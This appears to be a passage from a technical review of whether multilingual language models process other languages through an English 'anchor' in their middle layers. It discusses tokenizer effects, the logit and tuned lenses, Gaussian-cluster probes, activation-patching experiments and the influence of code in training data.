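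That byte carries little information, because it also begins 好 ("good"), 国 ("country") and thousands of other characters. Six first bytes cover all 20,992 positions in Unicode's main block of Chinese characters. A state that favours 0xE5 probably points towards some Chinese character, but the lens can't show which one, or whether it belongs to a Chinese or a Japanese word.

Whole characters can be ambiguous too, because Unicode gives most characters that Chinese and Japanese share a single code. For example, 花 means "flower" in both languages. This didn't affect Wendler and colleagues' results, because they compared Chinese only with English, but it would affect a test of a Japanese model.

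Zhong and colleagues left out words written identically in the two languages, but some of the remaining pairs share characters. "Music" is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese, so reading only the first character can't distinguish them. Words such as "table", which have the same spelling and meaning in English and French, cause a similar problem.

### Scoring a word that has several tokens

Testing only single-token words avoids most of these problems. But the 139 Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues used come from the small set of characters common enough to have their own tokens in Llama-2, so results for them may not apply to rarer words.

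For languages with split words, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the answer:

$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t\, \in\, \text{Start}(w)} p_t$$

Here Start(*w*) is the set of possible first tokens of the word *w*. For "flower", it includes "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word. For 花, it includes the character's own token and its first byte, 0xE8. The sum needs only one hidden state, but it can include probability that belongs to other words, such as "fish" or French "fleur", which also start with "f".

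Dropping words that share a first token with their English translation reduces this problem, but it also removes many of the French words most similar to English, and those words might have shown a different pattern.

Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a word. This method uses the whole word but penalises words with more tokens. In the made-up example below, "flower" is one token and its Russian translation is three.

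| Word | Probability at each step | First token only | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Russian word, equally favoured | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.4 |
| Russian word, easy after its first token | 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Even if the model gives every token in both words the same probability, multiplying the token probabilities makes "flower" look about six times as likely as the Russian word. Averaging per token (here, taking the cube root of the Russian word's product) corrects this but can create the opposite error. If the Russian word's first token is unlikely but the rest are easy to predict, the word ranks ahead of "flower", although the model gave its first token only a quarter of the probability it gave "flower".

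The model also predicts a word's later tokens from different hidden states than its first token. Once the start of a Russian word is in the context, the model will probably continue in Russian, whichever language was more probable before.

The number of tokens can also affect comparisons between models. The Japanese word 準備 ("preparation") would take six tokens in Llama-2 if neither character had its own token, but might take only one in a model with a large Japanese vocabulary. If each correct token had a probability of 0.7, the word would score 0.12 in Llama-2 and 0.7 in the other model. Some of the extra Japanese in Swallow could therefore come from the difference in token counts. This difference can't explain all the English in Llama-2, though, because the most likely single token for "préparation" was also English.

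*LinguaMap* (2026) identifies the language at each layer without a list of expected answers. It takes the most likely token at every position, joins these tokens into words, and runs a language identifier on the result. This works for ordinary text, but it misses a language whose tokens always rank second. The top tokens at neighbouring positions in a middle layer also may not form a real word.

Individual letters can help to tell closely related languages apart. Qian and Scherrer considered language identifiers unreliable for single short outputs, so in their models' generated text they also counted letters that only one of two languages uses, such as æ and ø in Norwegian and ä and ö in Swedish. The same count could be used on lens readings, but it would not help with a Japanese word written entirely in characters that Chinese also uses.

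### Other languages in Latin letters

Some tokens in the middle layers may look English only because they use the Latin alphabet. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French word for "door" into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens sometimes showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Hindi script appeared. A probe that treated every Latin-script token as English would misclassify these pieces.

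Saji and colleagues measured how often romanised tokens appeared for seven languages written in non-Latin scripts: Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They converted each correct answer into Latin letters and checked whether a matching token had a probability above 0.1 in any of the last ten layers. In Gemma-2-9B, romanised tokens appeared for every language except Chinese. The researchers suggest that Chinese was different because of its writing system and because models are trained on more Chinese than on most of the other languages.

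At any given layer, romanised tokens appeared in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word, but in up to about 20% for the last token in most languages. Most studies of the anchor read only the first token, so romanisation can explain very little of the English they found. It could have a larger effect on methods that score whole words or running text.

Some of the matches may be accidental. For the last token, any ending of the romanised word counted as a match, even a single letter. The threshold of 0.1 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

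The model might also use romanisation. When Saji and colleagues asked for translations in Latin letters, the answer appeared one or two layers earlier than in the native script. They suggest romanised forms may help a model handle scripts that need many tokens per word, but they have not tested this.

They also copied hidden states between translation prompts and found that states from romanised and native-script words had almost the same effect on the output. So the model seems to represent a concept similarly in either script. Whether that concept appears as English could then depend partly on which written forms have convenient tokens.

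### Effects on what the model learns

The tokenizer may also change how much a model relies on English. Wendler and colleagues suggested this because Llama-2's detour through English was weakest for Chinese when the model only had to repeat a word. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with at most 55% in the other languages.

The amount of training text doesn't explain this result. Llama-2 was trained on 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese. If more text meant less reliance on English, the detour should have been weaker for German than for Chinese.

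But the comparison covers only four languages, and Chinese differs from the others in many ways. Estonian breaks the pattern, since it overtook English early despite having almost no single-token words.

A comparison within one language would be more convincing. The German list has 45 single-token words and 59 split words, which share a script and a training corpus. If the detour were weaker for the single-token words, the tokenizer would be a likely cause. The two groups would need similar word frequencies, since common words are more likely to have their own tokens. Wendler and colleagues combined the groups in their charts.

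This comparison still couldn't show whether single tokens reduce the model's reliance on English or only make the other language easier for the lens to detect. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models that provide evidence independent of lens scores. Their tokenizer was built evenly across languages but still cut many Arabic words into fragments, and the models' features suggested that layers up to layer 3 of 12 mostly put those fragments back together.

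When the tokenizer kept words whole, the model could connect translations from its first layer. Splitting a word delayed this connection and weakened the word's links to the shared features that mattered most for the answer. The model therefore had fewer layers for working with meaning in Arabic, although a larger model would have more layers left for this.

Equal amounts of training text may not make a tokenizer fair. English, French and German have many letter sequences in common, so a sequence can become a token through its combined frequency in all three, while an Arabic sequence is counted in Arabic alone. Arabic also attaches short words such as "and" and "the" to the word that follows, which creates many rarer forms. Harrasse and colleagues concluded that their tokenizer still favoured English, but they tested only one tokenizer, so they couldn't measure how much of English's advantage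 came from it.

*Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) points out that byte tokens also make it harder for a model to learn what a particular Chinese character means, because the same bytes appear in other languages' text.

The strongest evidence that vocabulary affects learning comes from an experiment that kept the training text and the way it was split into tokens the same. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models, each on English and one of six other languages. Some models used the same ID for tokens that appear in both languages, such as "actor" in English and Spanish. In others, every Spanish token had a separate ID, even if it was spelled the same as an English one.

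The researchers then trained each model on English questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the second language. There are three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Second language | Score with shared tokens | Score with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 32.9% |

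Without shared tokens, little of what the models learned in English carried over, and their middle layers aligned meanings across languages much less clearly. This is consistent with the experiments on cloned languages, in which models often failed to connect two copies of English that had no tokens in common.

These results show that the tokenizer affects how much languages share. It might also affect which language becomes the anchor, but the results don't show this. Kallini and colleagues found that the tokens with matching meanings in Chinese and English text were often English words that Chinese writers had used. If those words help connect the two languages, the shared space might settle closer to English, but the study did not test this.

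### New tokens in continued pretraining

*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes adding tokens before continued pretraining as a well-established way to adapt Llama models to particular languages. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese tokens when they made Swallow, bringing its vocabulary to 43,176. Chinese-LLaMA-2's vocabulary grew to 55,296 tokens, of which 23,933 are Chinese.

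Every new token needs a new row in the unembedding matrix. Fujii and colleagues started each row at the average of the rows for the pieces that had previously made up the word. Llama-2 wrote 猫 ("cat") as the bytes 0xE7, 0x8C and 0xAB, so for any hidden state *h*, the new token's first logit was

$$U_{猫} \cdot h = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(U_{\text{E7}} \cdot h + U_{\text{8C}} \cdot h + U_{\text{AB}} \cdot h\right).$$

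The new token's logit starts as the average of the logits for its three bytes, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If those logits were 6, 0 and 0, the new token would start at 2. Adding the token therefore can't by itself put Japanese ahead in the lens. Later training can, by changing either the new token's row or the hidden states, but only a change in the hidden states would show that the middle layers had changed.

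One way to tell these explanations apart would be to apply Swallow's unembedding to Llama-2's hidden states, using prompts that both tokenizers split the same way. If the lens showed as much Japanese as it does with Swallow's own hidden states, changes to the output rows would be enough to explain the Japanese seen in Swallow. This test would work only if the two models still use roughly the same directions for the same information.

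Researchers could also compare models with and without added tokens. Fujii and colleagues did this for Japanese and found that the added tokens had little effect on performance except in summarisation, where they made the results worse.

Cui and Yao made a similar pair from Mixtral, an English-centric model. They trained both versions on the same 20 gigabytes of Chinese text with the same recipe.

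| Version | Chinese tokens in vocabulary | Chinese exam score (C-Eval) | English exam score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 1,459 of 32,000 | 54.2% | 67.1% |
| Extended tokenizer | 24,644 of 55,296 | 48.9% | 65.8% |

The extended version was worse at Chinese, perhaps because it had too little text to train so many new rows. This makes the pair useful for studying the anchor, because if the extended version showed more Chinese in its middle layers, the new vocabulary would be a much more likely explanation than better knowledge of Chinese.

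### Separating the tokenizer from the text

A clean test would vary the tokenizer and the training text independently. The table shows which anchor each explanation predicts if it works alone.

| Training text | Tokenizer with mostly English words | Tokenizer with mostly Chinese words |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English | Share: English. Vocabulary: English | Share: English. Vocabulary: Chinese |
| Mostly Chinese | Share: Chinese. Vocabulary: English | Share: Chinese. Vocabulary: Chinese |

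Llama-2 has mostly English training text and an English-heavy tokenizer, so the training-data and tokenizer explanations both predict an English anchor. If Baichuan-2's training text is mostly Chinese, both probably predict a Chinese anchor. Models whose tokenizer favors a different language from the one that dominates their training text would be more informative, because the two explanations would predict different anchors.

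In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. The models have about one billion parameters each and share the same design, starting values and sources of text. Their tokenizers come from existing models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.2, Qwen-3, BLOOM and Aya. Each model was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

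With these shares, the earlier distance calculation predicts the same moderate English lead in all 14 models:

$$2(0.40 - 0.15) = 0.5$$

If English's lead were much larger with GPT-2's tokenizer, which was designed for English, than with Qwen-3's, the difference would have to come from the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues designed their benchmark to test how well the models handle misspellings and unusual formatting, not to identify the language of their middle layers.

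Harrasse and colleagues made the opposite comparison, using one tokenizer for models trained on several language mixes. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) took the same approach with small models of English and Spanish, and notes that a tokenizer built from both languages is "implicitly bilingual". Even a model trained only on English would have Spanish tokens, so keeping the tokenizer fixed doesn't make it neutral.

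Changing the tokenizer also makes it difficult to keep the training data exactly the same, because tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Llama-2's tokenizer produced 1.43 billion tokens from Chinese Wikipedia, while Chinese-LLaMA-2's produced only 0.80 billion. By the second tokenizer's count, Chinese would make up about 0.07% of Llama-2's training data instead of 0.13%.

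Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied by tokenizer. A hundred billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma-2's tokenizer but 278 with Comma's. As a check, they also trained four models on equal amounts of text. A study of which language anchors the middle layers would need the same check, and would have to report each language's share of the training data in bytes or words as well as tokens.

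## Whether different probes name the same language

Most of the evidence so far comes from the logit lens. If another method found Chinese where the lens finds English, some of the English might come from the lens itself.

Researchers use two kinds of probe. A decoding probe turns a hidden state into words and checks what language they are in. A geometric probe compares the hidden state directly with those the model produces for text in known languages, and picks the language whose states are most similar.

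### Correcting the logit lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable for several models. In BLOOM, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. This is another reason not to conclude from Wu and colleagues' lens readings that BLOOM has a neutral shared space.

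In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from another family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

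Their alternative, the tuned lens, adjusts each state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Researchers fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, keeping the model fixed, so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The vector compensates for anything that later layers add to every state, and the matrix corrects for directions whose meaning changes between layers.

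The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in the models that Belrose and colleagues tested. The directions that most affected its predictions also tended to affect the model's own output. But Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it to look for a latent language. It is trained to turn any middle-layer state, even an English one, into the final non-English answer, so it would "optimize away" the detour through English that they were looking for.

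The flower example shows how this could happen. Suppose the third coordinate, which no token row uses, records the language of the text, with values around +1 for English and −1 for Chinese. A Chinese prompt might then produce the middle-layer state (1, 0, −0.8). The logit lens ignores the third coordinate and gives "flower" a probability of 0.71.

A tuned lens trained on both languages could learn to add 1.5 times the third coordinate to the second, because later layers do something similar. The state becomes (1, −1.2, −0.8), and 花 now ranks first with 0.78. The state already contained the information that the text is Chinese, but the tuned lens has applied some of the later layers' computation, so its output no longer shows which word was closer beforehand.

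The text used to train the lens matters too. A tuned lens trained only on English could learn to add a constant 1.5 to the second coordinate, which would give "flower" a probability of 0.97 even for the Chinese prompt. Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-TunedLens*, report a similar effect in Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. On a Hindi exam question about monopolies, an English-oriented tuned lens favoured English tokens, while one trained on English and ten South Asian languages increasingly produced Hindi. They illustrate this with only one question, but both lenses were applied to the same model, so the difference came from the lens.

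### Comparing a state with clusters

The geometric probe in these studies works as follows:

1. Run the model on sentences in each language and collect the hidden states at one layer.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, keeping 98% of the variation.
3. Fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cluster, to each language's states. Each has a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$.
4. For a new state *h*, compare the heights of the clusters at that point.

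If all languages are equally likely beforehand, the probability of language $\ell$ is

$$p(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a cluster. Together, the clusters form a Gaussian mixture model.

In the flower example, the English cluster is centred at (1, 0, +1) and the Chinese one at (1, 0, −1), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The state (1, 0, −0.8) is 0.2 from the Chinese centre and 1.8 from the English one. The height of each cluster at that state is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where *d* is the state's distance from the cluster's centre. This gives 0.98 for Chinese and 0.20 for English, so the probability of Chinese is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.20) = 0.83.

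| Probe, applied to (1, 0, −0.8) | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Tuned lens trained on both languages | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian clusters | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The logit lens and the geometric probe can both be right here, because the state is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one but still resembles other states from Chinese text. An anchor language is defined by closeness to words, so a geometric probe alone can't show that a model has no English anchor. The probe is more useful for testing whether the model translates its input into English, since translation should make middle-layer states from Chinese text look like states from English text.

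Geometric probes have their own bias because their clusters come from text in each input language, so any remaining trace of the prompt's language counts in that language's favour. Such traces are easy to find. Martins and Dunn trained classifiers to recognise about 200 languages from a small Llama model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The average score was 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. But as *Steering the Language Axis* points out, a successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

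Kim and Lee (2025) combined the two kinds of evidence in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*. They trained classifiers on hidden states in five languages, then assigned each token in the vocabulary to the language whose direction it most resembled. At the layer where the most tokens were assigned to Chinese, 16.4% of those tokens were actually Chinese in three models trained on substantial amounts of Chinese, compared with 3.9% in two English-centric models.

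They interpret this as an effect of the training data on the model's geometry. But even random token assignment would give a percentage equal to the Chinese share of the vocabulary. The three models with more Chinese training all belong to the Qwen family, so the difference may come largely from their tokenizer.

### Weak dominance in mGPT and BLOOM

In *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Shani and Basirat (2025) used Gaussian clusters to test whether a model processes other languages in the space of a dominant one. They studied the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, and English and Russian were prominent in mGPT's.

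They used translations of the same 100 sentences in nine languages. Two of these, Czech and Icelandic, were in neither model's training data. For each language *T*, they averaged the probability of *T*'s cluster over text in the other eight languages:

$$D(T) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S \neq T} \bar{p}(T \mid S)$$

A language that mediated between the others should have a much higher score than they do.

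The scores were close to zero in the early and late layers, where the clusters were well separated, and rose to about 0.1 for most languages in the middle layers. English scored 0.10 in both models, about the same as Arabic and slightly below French. Shani and Basirat see only weak signs of dominance, affecting a fraction of tokens, and conclude that the middle layers are better described as a shared space.

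They interpret a score of 0.1 as meaning that a language dominates about 10% of the tokens from other languages. But a probe that couldn't tell nine languages apart would give each a probability of 1/9, or 0.11. At layer 7 of mGPT, the nine scores add up to 0.95, which means that a token's own language received an average probability of only about

$$1 - \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.95 \approx 0.16.$$

So the scores may be better evidence that the languages are thoroughly mixed in the middle layers than that each language dominates a tenth of the others' tokens.

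The researchers also assigned every token to its most likely cluster. In the middle layers, fewer than 5% of tokens from any other language went to the English cluster in mGPT, and fewer than 3% in BLOOM. This is good evidence that these models don't turn their input into something resembling English text.

The Hindi cluster attracted the most tokens from other languages, with up to 35% of a language's tokens in each model. Training share doesn't seem to explain this, because Hindi isn't among the languages Shani and Basirat describe as prominent in either corpus. They suggest Hindi's punctuation or tokenization may be responsible. A widely spread cluster could also attract unusual states from any language.

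To see which words were most affected, they divided the probability of a token's own language by that of another language. Most tokens with a ratio below 0.1 were punctuation or proper nouns. The French nouns that fell strongly into the English cluster included "club", "dollars" and "scanner". Shared spelling can therefore affect even a geometric probe, which doesn't use the vocabulary.

These results count less against the share view than against internal translation. Both models are small and deliberately multilingual, so the share view predicts a weaker English anchor in them than in Llama-2. The researchers also seem to have fitted and scored the clusters on the same sentences, which would favour each token's own language.

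### Twelve models under both kinds of probe

Bayazit and colleagues compared the two families on the same hidden states, using up to 27 languages and up to 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, EuroLLM, Aya-23, OLMo-2 and Apertus. They fitted each cluster on up to 100 prompts and kept separate text for testing. They trained their tuned lenses on web text with the same number of examples from each of the 27 languages.

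For prompts with a known answer, they scored each language by its possible first tokens, as Wendler and colleagues had done. For ordinary text, they decoded short continuations from middle-layer states and ran a language identifier on them.

Each probe therefore gives a set of language probabilities $q(\ell)$, which the researchers summarised with four measures:

- **Entropy** again measures how widely the probability is spread, here across languages instead of tokens.
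- **Dominance** is the probability of the leading language. Unlike Shani and Basirat's score, it can be high because the prompt's own language leads.
- **Pivot rate** is the fraction of prompts for which the leading language is not the language of the task.
- **Agreement** is the fraction of prompts for which two probes give the same leading language.

Here is a made-up example for one Turkish prompt, with entropy in bits.

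| Probe | English | Turkish | French | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.5 | Yes, to English |
| Gaussian clusters | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.7 | No |

The two probes have different leading languages, so they don't agree on this prompt.

In the translation test, English was strongest in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, where the target language also became likely earlier. The task affected how clear these patterns were. Copying a word gave sharp readings, while filling in a missing word gave flatter ones with more competing languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

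The choice of probe made a large difference on ordinary text. The researchers used exam questions in ten languages other than English from INCLUDE, a multilingual test. The raw logit lens gave English substantially more probability than it had in the tests with known answers. The tuned lens gave more to the language of the question, as expected from Wendler and colleagues' argument.

The Gaussian clusters also gave English less probability than the raw lens did, particularly in the third quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.1, for example, the clusters already favoured the language of the question while English was still prominent under the lens.

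In Apertus, both probes gave English little probability. But the clusters sometimes gave more probability to a third language than to the question's language, so a low probability for English doesn't mean that a model is working in the question's language.

The table compares four of the models, in order of their accuracy on INCLUDE.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Decoding probes | Gaussian clusters |
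|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English competes strongly | Pivots to English and other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Moderate number of confident pivots | One language clearly leads at nearly every layer, with few confident pivots |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | English weaker than in Llama-2 | Marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | English weakest | Pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

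The order of the models under the lens fits fairly well with the view that a language's share of the training data decides the anchor, but the geometric measurements don't follow a simple order. OLMo-2 and Llama-2 were both trained mostly on English, yet their clusters differ greatly. In Llama-2, the degree to which single languages dominate clusters drops sharply near the start and recovers in the middle-to-late layers. In OLMo-2, it stays high throughout, so languages remain separate even though almost all the training text was English. Neither multilingual ability alone nor English's share therefore predicts where languages mix.

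The subject of the questions mattered much less, with curves of similar shape for science, arts and humanities, and social science. Adding more candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when the same probability is spread over more options. Pivot rates from studies with different language lists are therefore not directly comparable.

### How the readings change during training

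Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through ten checkpoints each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted a pivot only if a language other than the prompt's had a probability of at least 0.6, to exclude small fluctuations.

In OLMo-2, the clusters were already well separated at the first checkpoint, and confident pivots stayed rare under this probe. Under the decoding probe, dominance settled over the first 20–30% of the period, and confident pivots were moderately common and slowly increased. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model separates languages early in its hidden states but keeps an English bias in how it turns those states into words.

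In Apertus, by contrast, the readings from both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, and dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9. Yet the two probes rarely gave the same leading language. Their agreement was low throughout training in both models, and especially low in Apertus.

A change in the training mix can't explain the sharp shift in Apertus. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) kept the 8-billion-parameter model on its first mixture until 7 trillion tokens, well after the last of these checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo-2's pretraining also used a single mixture, of about 3.9 trillion tokens.

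A latent-language reading can thus change a lot while each language's share stays the same. Two models with the same shares could give different readings simply because one had more training. But most of the changes were in the last quarter of the layers, so they may reflect how a model chooses its output language more than which language anchors it.

Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, to shift models toward English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. They found no systematic shift toward English, and the effects of tuning were much smaller than the changes during pretraining. Mixing base and instruction-tuned models in a comparison is therefore probably less of a problem than mixing probes.

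### What both probes support

A difference between models is better evidence about training data if it appears in both the logit lens and the clusters. A difference that appears only in the logit lens could come from the unembedding, and one that appears only in the clusters could come from traces of the input language that are unrelated to the anchor.

Llama-2 and Apertus come closest to passing this test. Under the lens, English is prominent in Llama-2 and weak in Apertus, and the clusters show some pivots to English in Llama-2 but almost none in Apertus. The language mix is also known for both. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list about 8,640 billion tokens in Apertus's first mixture, including 4,815 billion of English web text (about 56%) and 3,557 billion of text in other languages (about 41%). Most of the rest is code.

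English is still the largest language in Apertus, so the share view predicts a weaker English anchor and not a switch to another language. The earlier distance calculation gives English a lead of

$$2(0.56 - s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the next-largest language. Since that share is somewhere between 0 and 0.41, the lead is between 0.3 and 1.1, compared with about 1.8 in Llama-2. The readings fit this prediction, though they can't show whether the anchor weakened by the right amount.

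Aya-23 is a less convincing case. Under the lens, English is weaker in Aya-23 than in Llama-2, but the clusters show a marked temporary rise in English. In OLMo-2, by contrast, English is stronger under the decoding probe than in the clusters. If the clusters showed how strongly English anchors a model, OLMo-2 should be among the most English of the four. A high share of English in the training data may therefore make English words easy to decode without making states from other languages resemble states from English text.

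Bayazit and colleagues can't determine which probe is closer to the truth because there is no known answer to check against. Their main comparisons use only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one type of geometric probe, and they include no very low-resource languages. They didn't change the hidden states to test how later layers use them. Qian and Scherrer did this in other models, and their results mostly matched the logit lens on where English appears.

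Apertus and Llama-2 differ in more than English's share of the training data. Apertus has its own tokenizer and was trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, while Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Apertus therefore had far more text in languages other than English, which might have weakened the English reading even if English's share had been the same.

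## Why English may pull harder than its share of the text

The readings for Llama-2 and Apertus fit the share view, but they don't rule out that each English token has more influence than a token of another language. The best recent evidence that English has a special position comes from Qian and Scherrer, who changed hidden states instead of only reading them.

Like Dumas and colleagues, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If the output changes, the inserted state carried information that later layers use.

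### A switch to English before the content arrives

Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, using four kinds of donor state:

- **Matched:** the state from the good translation of the same sentence.
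- **Shuffled:** the state from the good translation of a different sentence.
- **Averaged:** the mean state over all the good translations.
- **Difference:** the mean state of the good translations minus that of the bad ones, which they added to the bad run's own state.

Only the matched state contains the meaning of the particular sentence. If the other states work just as well, the sentence's meaning isn't the information that matters.

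For Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, English was the target of the good direction in six of the pairs. The table shows how much closer patching moved the output to the correct English translation, measured by character and word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Donor state | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Averaged | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

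Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the outputs were in English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as the matched one, so the switch depended on a language signal. Adding one fixed direction was enough to cause the switch, like moving along the language coordinate in the flower example. Qian and Scherrer couldn't produce the switch with a few features from a sparse autoencoder, and nearly all the outputs stayed in their original language.

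Content began to matter one layer later. On a reading test with four possible answers, accuracy with the matched state rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled state stayed near the chance level of 25%. The other two models showed the same order.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
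| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The steps are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10–13.

Every donor prompt in the English tests included a request for English. Patching alone therefore shows only that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for Russian or Hindi, which isn't quite the same as English being the default. The logit lens provides some evidence that it is. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. English wasn't the requested language, although it was the language of the source sentence.

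The default may not be English alone. Qian and Scherrer describe it as an "English and high-resource Latin default", because other well-resourced languages in Latin script can also switch early. In Gemma, though, the evidence for this seems to rest on a single pair, in which the good direction was Russian to German. Swedish also has plenty of training text and uses Latin letters, but it separated from Nynorsk only at layer 24. The two languages are so similar that separating them may have been harder than switching from Chinese to German.

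These experiments show a default but not its cause, because Qian and Scherrer didn't vary the training data. Alibaba hasn't published the language shares of Qwen's training data, and if English made up most of the training text for all three models, its share alone could explain the result.

### How much extra weight English could have

The earlier distance calculation can include an extra pull. If each English token counts *w* times, the best position for the middle layers changes from 2*s* − 1 to

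$$c = \frac{ws - (1-s)}{ws + (1-s)}.$$

If each English token counts *w* times as much as a token of the other language, English remains the anchor as long as its share *s* is above 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* were 2, English would remain the anchor until its share fell below a third, and the middle layers of a model trained on equal shares would sit at +0.33.

The balanced models show little sign of a weight that large. LLM-jp-v2.0, trained on half English and half Japanese text, showed almost no English when it worked in Japanese, though English led when the answers were in French. In the equal-share model from Harrasse and colleagues, the other four languages shared fewer features with English than with one another. Any extra pull from English may therefore be fairly small, or limited to languages with little text of their own.

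### Code and mathematics

Official shares leave out the English in code and mathematics, so some of English's apparent extra pull could come from undercounting, even if *w* is 1. In the mixture of English and 30 other languages described earlier, counting all the mathematics and code as English would raise English's share from 36.9% to about 67%. The distance calculation would then give English a lead of 0.97 over Russian, the next-largest language, instead of 0.38. The true figure is in between, because symbols aren't English and not every programmer writes comments in English.

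*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* used the logit lens to show how English can appear during programming tasks. It examined CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models translated code between seven programming languages. In one example, CodeLlama converted a loop from Java to Rust, which marks a range of numbers with two dots. The middle layers showed words such as "interval", "range" and "until", none of which is a keyword in either language.

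The researchers sorted tokens into English and programming keywords with word lists, but some words, such as "while", belong to both categories. A high English score therefore doesn't always mean that the model has stopped using programming vocabulary.

Comparing CodeLlama with Llama-2 could help show whether training on code strengthens a model's English anchor when it processes other languages. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. If code does have this effect, CodeLlama's middle layers should show more English than Llama-2's on the same French and Chinese prompts. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison or measured how the latent language changes with the amount of code in pretraining.

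Studies that compare code with English through cosine similarity need particular care, because the similarity can track the length of the code. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, tested three code models on solutions to the same problems in 11 programming languages. Python solutions averaged about 280 characters and Rust solutions about 1,700. At some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming language's similarity to English problem descriptions had a correlation of 0.96 with the length of its code.

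All the hidden states shared a large common component, so even random pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer. Diera and colleagues subtracted the average state and compared only programs of similar length. Scripting languages were then closest to English, whereas earlier work had emphasised C and its relatives. The researchers conclude that Python's special role comes from its closeness to English, not from a central position among programming languages. This supports a link between code and English, but it doesn't show that the link affects how a model processes other human languages.

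### Translations with English on one side

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that developers often build multilingual datasets by translating from English. The translated text counts as German or Hindi in a breakdown of the training data by language, even if its content and phrasing follow the English original.

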